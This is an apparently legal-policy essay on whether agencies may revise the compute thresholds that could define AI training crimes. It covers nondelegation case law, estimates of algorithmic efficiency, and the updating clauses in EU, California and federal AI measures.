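# Agency-Updated Compute Thresholds and the Delegation of Criminal Lawmaking

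## Compute thresholds, crimes and delegated rules

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies to whoever trains an artificial intelligence model. Governments began to adopt such thresholds in 2023, mainly to decide which developers must report their work and test their models. A legislature could go further and make it a crime to train above the threshold without permission. The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a threshold that covers only the most powerful models one year will miss equally powerful ones a few years later.

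Letting a government agency revise a compute threshold would be faster than amending the statute, but each downward revision would turn some lawful conduct into a crime. The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law, including criminal law. Courts have long considered how much of that power Congress can hand to an agency, and on what terms, and they worked out much of the answer in cases about tariffs and drugs.

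### What the number counts

A developer trains a model by running a large amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The similar abbreviations FLOPS and FLOP/s refer to speed, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled.

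*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for the 604,800 seconds in a week, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Several American proposals have used a threshold of 10^26, which is about 530,000 times larger. A developer with 25,000 of these chips would need about 21 weeks to reach it, and longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster never run at full speed all the time. Faster chips would reach the threshold sooner, but the number of operations needed would be the same.

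No standard method exists for measuring training compute, and people disagree about which operations to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the one long run that gives a model its general knowledge. The European Union's AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model afterwards. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1 percent of pre-training compute, though in one large case it was about 14 percent. A difference of that size hardly matters for a duty to file a report, but it could decide whether a criminal defendant is guilty, so a criminal statute would have to define the counted operations more carefully than a reporting rule needs to.

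### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because they can apply it early. A developer can estimate a training run's compute from its plans, keep a running total during the run, and have the chip supplier confirm the figure afterwards without seeing how the model works. Training cost also rises with compute, so universities and small firms stay well below a high threshold. The early estimate matters most for criminal law, because it lets a developer learn whether a run will exceed the threshold before committing to it. A ban based on what a finished model can do would not offer that assurance, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

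The weakness of compute thresholds is that they measure danger only indirectly, using compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built from nested proxies easily stop serving their original purpose. A model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as compute increases, but its practical abilities improve less smoothly. Some specialized models can also be dangerous at a small fraction of the compute of a general one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 allowed for such models by setting a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

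Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, accept the point and limit their proposal accordingly. They want the threshold to be an initial filter that identifies models for closer study, and argue that it generally should not determine by itself which precautions a developer must take. A criminal ban relies more heavily on the threshold than they propose. A licensing system removes some of that reliance, since the developer can lawfully cross the threshold once an official has reviewed the particular project.

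### Statutes, regulations and the parts of a crime

A statute is a law enacted by a legislature. A regulation is a rule issued by an agency, nearly always under authority granted by a statute, and it cannot override the statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that agencies have more specialized knowledge than legislators and can change rules far more easily, while statutes have greater democratic legitimacy and can be challenged in court on fewer grounds. A legislature can also put part of a definition in a statute and leave the rest to an agency. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum training cost of $100 million in the statute and let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027.

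The case for setting compute thresholds by regulation is strong when the technology changes fast. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper, recommends the thresholds as a practical, though indirect, measure of risk and urges governments to let regulators revise them quickly. Such a grant of power is called delegation, in which a statute authorizes an agency to make rules that bind the public.

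A crime normally has a conduct element (*actus reus*), which is the act the law forbids, and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is what the defendant must have known or intended. The law then attaches a penalty. A Tennessee bill of December 2025, described in PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*, has all three in a single provision. The conduct is training an AI system, with any amount of compute, to do certain things, such as giving emotional support in open-ended conversation. The word "knowingly" sets the mental element, and the offense is punished as a Class A felony.

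In that bill, the legislators wrote every part themselves. Federal law often divides the work between Congress and an agency. Congress sets the penalty and forbids people to break the agency's rules, and those rules define some or all of the prohibited conduct. Drug law is a familiar example. An executive agency adds substances to the lists that Congress created, and the Supreme Court upheld an expedited version of that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

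Federal law already attaches criminal penalties to a compute threshold set by an agency. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) prohibit Americans from making certain investments in companies linked to China. According to the text in AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the prohibition covers investment in a company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training used mainly biological sequence data. Treasury set both thresholds, but Congress set the penalty. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a person who willfully violates a regulation issued under that act can receive a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

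Under its rule, Treasury must periodically reassess whether the compute criterion still addresses the threat, and it may update the figure by public notice. It can therefore change what an investor may go to prison for without a vote in Congress. An amendment does not affect earlier acts, and penalties for those acts remain enforceable, so an investor who willfully broke the old limit stays liable even if Treasury later raises it.

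Civil penalties and prison sentences require different mental states. For an ordinary acquisition, a civil penalty requires only that the investor knew the target was a covered company, and in the AGORA text "knowledge" includes having reason to know. A prison sentence requires a willful violation, and federal courts generally read "willfully" in such laws to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

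The U.S. Department of the Treasury may soon drop the 10^25 figure. Congress gave the investment program its own statute in December 2025, and Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposes rules to carry it out. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the proposal would drop the present tests of end use and compute and prohibit investment in covered companies that develop any AI system. The 2024 rule stays in force in the meantime. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) reports that Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to issue new or updated regulations.

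### What existing thresholds require

The Treasury rule punishes people who invest in a developer, rather than the developer for training. Most other compute thresholds trigger reporting and safety duties. Executive Order 14110 required companies above its threshold to notify the government of their plans and share the results of adversarial testing, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

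None of these measures makes it a crime in itself to train a model above a stated number of operations, though the Treasury rule seems to come closest among enacted federal laws. Two proposed bills come closer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would require developers of high-compute models to get a permit before training or deployment. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for violating a ban on superintelligent AI, which they define by capabilities such as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A law that combined the two approaches, with prison terms for training or deploying a model above a compute threshold without a permit, would use only legal devices that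 Congress has used before. Its constitutional difficulty would come from letting an agency change the threshold.

### The basic rule on delegation

Article I of the Constitution vests federal legislative powers in Congress, and courts derive from it the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its legislative power to another body. Applied strictly, the doctrine would rule out most modern regulation. The Supreme Court stated the working test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). A 1922 tariff statute let the President raise or lower an import duty, by no more than half the rate Congress had set, to equalize the costs of producing the goods at home and in the main competing country. President Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer challenged the increase. Chief Justice Taft wrote for a unanimous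 Court that a delegation is lawful if Congress lays down an "intelligible principle" to which the delegate must conform, and the Court held that the statute's aim of equalizing costs met this test.

The President's role in *Hampton* was similar to the one an agency would have in updating a compute threshold. Congress chose a number and a purpose, expected the facts to change, and left an official to adjust the number to serve that purpose. But the importer owed two more cents a pound, while a developer who exceeded a revised threshold could go to prison. Judges and scholars disagree about whether the same degree of guidance from Congress is enough in both cases.

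### Three invented statutes

A concrete text makes the dispute easier to follow. The statute below is invented, as are its three updating clauses. Suppose that Congress enacts this:

> Whoever knowingly carries out, without a license from the Agency, a training run of more than 10^26 operations commits a felony and may be imprisoned for up to ten years.

The conduct element is carrying out an unlicensed run above the compute threshold. "Knowingly" ordinarily means that the defendant knew the relevant facts, here the size of the run and the lack of a license, not that they knew the law. Because the threshold is part of the conduct element, anyone who can change it can change the crime. An unlicensed run of 6 × 10^25 operations is lawful under this text. If the Agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25, the same run becomes a felony from the day the change takes effect.

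The starting threshold would already cover the largest developers, so they would need licenses from the first day. In late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Lowering the threshold would mainly affect the next-largest companies, which may have had no dealings with the Agency before.

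The open-ended statute adds this clause:

> The Agency may by regulation change the threshold as it finds necessary to protect the public.

Congress has specified only a purpose. The Agency may raise or lower the compute threshold by any amount, and it alone decides what the public needs protection from.

The guided statute gives the Agency a narrower power:

> After public notice and comment, the Agency may by regulation lower the threshold if it finds that models trained with less compute match the capabilities that models trained with 10^26 operations had at enactment, and that the models trained with less compute pose a serious risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. When it sets the new threshold, it must consider measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, capability test results and the burden on lawful research.

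Here the Agency must establish two things before it acts, and a court can review whether the evidence supports them. But the Agency still chooses the new number, and two careful officials could read the same evidence and choose different ones, such as 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25.

The indexed statute takes that choice away:

> The threshold for each calendar year is 10^26 operations divided by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since enactment, but never less than 10^24 operations. The Agency shall measure the gain each year and publish it before the year begins.

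Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. The threshold is 10^26/*G*, with a floor of 10^24, where *G* is the factor by which efficiency has grown since enactment. If *G* is 4, developers need a quarter of the original compute for the same result, and the threshold falls to 2.5 × 10^25. The threshold reaches the floor when *G* is 100, and only Congress can lower it further. The Agency doesn't choose the threshold directly, but it must decide which models to compare and on which tests, and different choices can produce quite different values of *G*.

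## How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the two as an example of one model being more efficient than another. A statute based only on the number of training operations could have required a license for the weaker model but not the stronger one.

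Developers raise algorithmic efficiency by redesigning the model, changing the training procedure or choosing better data. Researchers measure the gain by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same performance.

### The formula for a constant level of capability

Let *d* be the number of months in which the compute needed for a given performance halves. After *d* months a developer needs half the original compute, after 2*d* months a quarter, and after *t* months the original amount divided by 2^(*t*/*d*). A legislature that wants to keep covering the same level of capability has to lower its threshold at the same rate:

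> T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/d)

Here T0 is the threshold at enactment and T(t) is the threshold *t* months later. The factor 2^(*t*/*d*) is the efficiency gain *G* in the indexed statute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard estimate of *d*. It covers models published between 2012 and 2023 and reports a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At 8 months, a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations would halve three times in two years, to 1.25 × 10^25. If the legislature instead keeps the threshold at 10^26, a developer who stays just under it can build, after two years, a model that would have taken nearly 8 × 10^26 operations at enactment.

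The confidence interval for *d* runs from 5 to 14 months. With *d* at 5 months the threshold falls to about 3.6 × 10^24, and with *d* at 14 months it falls only to about 3.0 × 10^25, so measurement error alone moves the criminal line by a factor of about eight. An unlicensed run of 10^25 operations would be a felony under the first threshold and lawful under the second, even though Congress's aim was the same in both cases. The gap between the two thresholds grows from a factor of about 3 after one year to about 70 after four. An agency that projects an old trend forward will therefore do worse each year than one that measures again.

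### Where the historical gains came from

Ho and colleagues used published or newly measured results from about 231 language models on the same collections of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, *N*, and amount of training data, *D*. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data more effective every year, at a steady exponential rate. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two rates.

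Their preferred version of the equation gave a halving time of 8.4 months. When they pooled the ten best-performing of about 90 versions, the median fell only slightly, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. They also warn that the method cannot reliably measure progress over short periods, which is a serious limitation for an agency that must publish a new figure every year.

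In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without each one and compared the compute needed to reach the same error. Together, the inventions they tested or found in the literature gave a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas the trend in the 2024 paper implies about 22,000-fold.

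Much of the difference seems to come from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's compute budget in 2023, and got a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data together accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

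The historical rate of efficiency gains is a doubtful guide to the future because developers have already switched to transformers and cannot get that gain again. Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical series of ever-larger modern models to show how much the choice of baseline matters. The series appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. A statute would need to name the methods in use at enactment as its baseline. Otherwise, the agency could report almost any rate by choosing an older or newer baseline.

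The evidence for scale dependence is limited. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a survey of the field by a research organization that tracks AI trends, notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the results for large models rest on a very long extrapolation. A threshold of 10^26 is almost four orders of magnitude above even the scale they were extrapolated to.

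If gains do depend on scale, the law might slow the algorithmic progress that its threshold updates are meant to track. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow this progress substantially, because developers would stop reaching the sizes at which new methods become useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but offers another possible explanation: developers may have invented methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If so, developers held below a threshold might look for methods that work well at smaller sizes, and capability under the threshold would keep rising. Nobody has tested which would happen.

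### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured more recent progress on a wider set of tasks. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in size. They attributed the remaining improvement to efficiency, and their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year.

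That figure depends heavily on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4-fold a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. Over two years, the first rate would lower a threshold of 10^26 to about 6 × 10^24 and the second to 2.5 × 10^23.

A more direct method is to pick a capability level and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released from 2023 to 2025. Across capability levels, the compute required fell by a median of 16-fold a year and by a subjectively weighted average of 57-fold. The rate varied enormously between levels, and for one it was almost 30,000-fold a year. After considering other work, Scher expected a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

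These studies differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing capability. They can often do so with little compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models because the compute used for the larger model distorts the comparison. Catch-up seems more relevant to a law meant to keep a dangerous capability in licensed hands, since a copied capability can do as much harm as an original one. But Scher's figures are probably too high, because developers increasingly tune new models to the tests and because the method selects whichever model appears to have used the least compute, including any whose compute was underestimated.

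The lowest recent estimate comes from a controlled experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and data collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, at 10^19 operations, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han give several reasons why the true figure for large models may be higher, including that some improvements only help in bigger runs.

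The table applies each central estimate to a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Source | Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time | Threshold after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
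| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 2 months | 3.1 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 1,300. At Epoch AI's best guess, the indexed statute would reach its floor of 10^24 after exactly two years. Anson Ho, who wrote that survey and was a lead author of both earlier papers, gives an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year and calls the evidence shoddy. Ho also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 paper assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Without that assumption, growth might be as much as nine times slower.

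*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of algorithmic progress into a figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The estimate it relies on most concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, so an agency could not apply the combined figure directly to a training threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold. The compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold in a typical year, but the evidence does not support the more exact figure that a criminal threshold requires.

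The rate may also differ from one ability to another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that developers could get from a given amount of pre-training. It fitted curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six tests the old curves still described the new models well, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising. A threshold tied to mathematics would therefore need to fall faster than one tied to most of the other tests. The guided statute concerns mass-casualty harm, and an average over general tests could be a poor measure of how quickly that risk is spreading.

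### Spending more compute when the model runs

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it do more work on each question, for instance by reasoning at length or trying many answers. The operations a model performs when someone runs it, called inference compute, normally do not count toward a training threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how far inference compute can replace training compute. Raising inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude above the most economical level usually saves about two orders of magnitude in training compute. In mathematics and coding, an increase of five to six orders of magnitude usually saves three to four. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if its user ran it with 100 to 1,000 times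 as much compute on each task.

A company serving millions of people could hardly afford that, but it might be cheap for an attacker who needs only one good answer. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for an average of about $24 each, and argues that running costs matter little for catastrophic risk. A commenter on Scher's post disagreed, saying that running current models on the most demanding tasks they can do still costs a significant amount.

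Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take inference compute into account when calculating thresholds. This would be awkward in a criminal statute whose conduct element is a training run. The developer finishes the run before anyone uses the model, and a later user may decide how much compute to spend on each question. Congress could instead have the agency assume a standard amount of inference compute when it compares models, and lower the training threshold to allow for it. The assumed amount would then affect who commits a crime. Scher tested reasoning models at their highest settings, which makes recent models look more efficient in training than they would if tested with a fixed amount of inference compute.

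Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar adjustment for distillation. When a developer builds on an existing model, regulators would allow for a reduction in compute of up to about 10-fold, so a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations could count as if it had used 10^26.

### Lowering the number and raising it

Holding capability constant requires a falling threshold, which makes more conduct criminal each year. A legislature that wanted to cover only the leading models would instead need a rising threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 5-fold a year. To keep up with that growth, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. Holding capability constant with an eight-month halving time would lower it to 1.25 × 10^25, which is 200 times smaller. Unlicensed runs between those two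 thresholds would be felonies only if the legislature chose to hold capability constant.

Heim and Koessler give reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Falling compute requirements are a reason to lower it. A regulator should raise it if experience shows that models above it pose little risk, so that attention goes to the ones that might. They add that better algorithms and cheaper chips bring less wealthy developers within reach of a given threshold, which makes compliance more burdensome and oversight more costly. The same efficiency gain can therefore support a lower threshold, because dangerous capabilities require less compute, or a higher one, because the law begins to cover developers it was not written for.

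The choice depends partly on what happens to a dangerous capability after it first appears. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that responsible work on the most advanced models may give people time to develop safety practices and defenses before the same capabilities spread. If those defenses arrive in time, a legislature can let the threshold rise and concentrate on new capabilities. Otherwise, the older capability remains dangerous and reaches more people every year. Heim and Koessler likewise list the number and skill of malicious actors and society's ability to withstand attacks among the factors that should influence the threshold, and measurements of algorithmic efficiency don't cover either.

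Another option is to replace raw compute with a better proxy for risk, such as effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the methods used. In principle, this would let the threshold stay fixed, because the count would rise as algorithms improved. But effective compute would be much harder for regulators to measure than operations, and a developer would need to know its own efficiency relative to a baseline before it could tell whether a planned run was legal.

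### Which parts of an update are measurement

Once someone has specified the comparison, much of the work is routine measurement. The agency runs a fixed set of tests on a fixed set of models, determines how much compute went into each model, and finds the smallest amount that now reaches the old score. Two competent teams should get similar answers, which a third could check.

Specifying the comparison involves more judgment, because somebody has to choose which abilities to test, which baseline methods to use, how much inference to allow and how to treat distilled models. The evidence above suggests that several of these choices could change the result by a factor of ten or more over a few years. They are policy choices, even in a technical appendix, because they depend on which harms the law is meant to prevent and whom it is meant to reach. Congress could make most of them in the statute,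 but whether it must depends on how courts distinguish finding a fact from making law.

The agency must also choose which halving time to use when the estimate is uncertain, and statisticians can't settle that choice for it. If the evidence supports any halving time between 5 and 14 months, the agency can use the middle of the range or either end. Using the fast end protects the public against underestimated progress, while using the slow end avoids punishing people whose models are less capable than the agency thinks.

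Even measuring algorithmic efficiency would be hard. Epoch AI attributes much of the current disagreement about it to missing data, since developers often do not disclose their training compute. A licensing agency could demand the figures for runs above its threshold, but the most informative runs are below it, where developers match older capabilities with less compute and need no license. To measure efficiency well, the agency would need a reporting requirement that covers smaller runs than the criminal prohibition does.

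An early draft of California's SB 1047 tried to avoid the need to revise the compute threshold. As Pistillo and Villalobos recount, the draft would have covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on commonly used tests as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This wording would have held capability constant without any action by an agency, but it would also have left each developer to choose the tests, estimate the efficiency gain, and bear the risk of being wrong. The legislature replaced it before passing the bill.

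## Who may change the number under AI laws and bills

The version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed in 2024 no longer required developers to make this estimate and had a state agency set the number instead. Later measures have mostly started from the same figure, 10^26 operations, but they differ on who may change it and in which direction. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also uses this figure. The Department of Energy would evaluate systems trained with more compute than that, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

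The table compares six updating clauses. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, are in force. SB 1047 was vetoed, and the other three are federal bills. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 is defunct; its text is in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was introduced on July 23, 2026, the same day the AI Kill Switch Act appeared.

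| Measure | Starting threshold | Who may change it | Standard for the change | Direction | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Reflect the state of the art | Either | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | State agency, by regulation (compute figure only) | Cover models with a significant risk of critical harm | Either | Civil penalties |
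| SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, on a state agency's yearly advice | Keep up with the most advanced models | Either | Civil penalty of $1 million per violation |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | 10^26 | Congress, on the Commerce Secretary's advice | Capability to pose weapons or cyber risks | Either | 10 years in prison for deploying a prohibited model |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Cover models that present catastrophic risk, and no others | Up only | 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order |
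| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of compute | Homeland Security Secretary determines the market price | Current prices | Up as compute gets cheaper | Fine of $20 million a day for defying an order |

### Agencies that decide and agencies that advise

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission the broadest power in the table. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical change makes this necessary. The article's examples are better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law without either having voted for it.

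The Commission can also designate a single model that falls below the threshold without changing the threshold itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the Commission would consider criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. An outdated threshold is therefore less harmful in Europe than it would be in a law with no other test. The threshold also creates only a presumption, so a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. A rebuttable presumption like this would be too uncertain for a criminal statute.

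SB 1047 would have given California's Government Operations Agency the narrower task of setting one compute figure for training a new model and another for fine-tuning an existing one. The fine-tuning threshold started at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million. Every other part of the definition was fixed. If the agency had not issued a regulation by January 1, 2027, the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. Such a default would matter even more in a criminal law, because without one a late regulation could leave people unsure what the offense was.

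A year later the same legislature kept the power to change the number for itself. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must review every year whether the definitions still fit the technology and send its recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The number stays at 10^26 until legislators pass a new bill. The department must consider, among other things, how well a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply. SB 53 includes this factor for the sake of a reporting duty, but it is also the most important one for someone who could go to prison for training a model.

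New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by AEI, a Washington research institute, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have followed the advisory model at the federal level. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model, based on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that AI models could pose. Under the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues, by the time the first recommendation was due, a model trained with 1.4 × 10^25 operations could match one that had needed 10^26. Congress would still have had to legislate, because the advisory model requires elected members to vote on each change to the law's reach.

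### A power to raise the number but not lower it

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could "by regulation increase" the compute threshold. No clause allows a decrease. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Any change would go through the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule.

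The standard for setting the number doesn't fit this one-way power well. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In choosing the level, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations now posed catastrophic risk, they would have to consider that finding but could not lower the threshold to cover those models.

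A power only to raise the threshold is still useful because it lets the agency exempt developers who no longer need watching, without letting it extend the law to anyone Congress left out. If the threshold defined a crime, each update would legalize some conduct without criminalizing any more. That would remove the main objection to letting an agency change the number, but it would also remove the main reason for giving the agency that power.

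The timing clause seems better suited to a power to lower the threshold. A new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations arising from then on. Developers would need that time if the threshold fell, because they might have to redesign a planned run or apply for permission, but they don't need six months to prepare for a duty to end.

The bill defines more carefully which operations count toward the total, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other substantial modification the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer therefore could not stay under 10^26 operations by splitting one project into an initial run and later modifications. But it would have to keep a running total over the model's life, and could cross the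 threshold months after the main run ended.

### A line drawn in dollars

The AI Kill Switch Act takes a different approach. It covers AI systems whose development used compute worth more than $100 million at current market prices, as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines them. To convert that line into operations, divide the budget by the price of using a chip for an hour, and multiply by the number of operations the chip performs in that hour:

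> threshold in operations = ($100 million / price per chip-hour) × operations per chip-hour

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, sustains about 400 trillion operations per second in a well-run training cluster, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. In August 2026 the median listed price for renting one was $3.38 an hour. At that price $100 million buys about 29.6 million chip-hours, enough for 4.3 × 10^25 operations. If the price halved, the same money would buy 8.5 × 10^25. The $100 million line therefore corresponds to more operations as compute gets cheaper, even if no one amends the statute.

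A cost threshold moves in the opposite direction from one that holds capability constant. Suppose the price of an operation halves and algorithmic efficiency doubles. A developer spending just under $100 million can then run twice as many operations, and each contributes twice as much. The most capable model outside the law now matches one that would have needed four times the compute this budget bought at the start. A cost threshold keeps the law focused on companies that can spend heavily, which is useful if the aim is to spare small firms. However, it tracks the developer's budget more closely than the danger of the model.

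Prices can also rise. The median H100 rental price was about $3.00 an hour in August 2025, and its increase over the following year lowered the line, by this calculation, from 4.8 × 10^25 operations to 4.3 × 10^25. Newer chips may have been cheaper per operation, and a Secretary who used their prices would have reached a different answer. The Secretary's choice of seller matters even more. Listed H100 prices in August 2026 ran from $1.49 an hour on the cheapest marketplaces to $12.29 at the large cloud companies. The low price puts the line at 9.7 × 10^25 operations and the high one at 1.2 × 10^25, about an eight-fold difference.

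The date used to price the compute also matters. SB 1047 would have used average cloud prices at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed them, so that later market changes could not alter a model's status. The Kill Switch Act's reference to current prices seems to allow a finished model to fall outside the law when compute gets cheaper and to be covered again if prices rise. That would be an inconvenience for a company deciding whether it must maintain a shutdown system, but a serious defect in a criminal statute unless the text fixed the price as of a stated day before the training run began.

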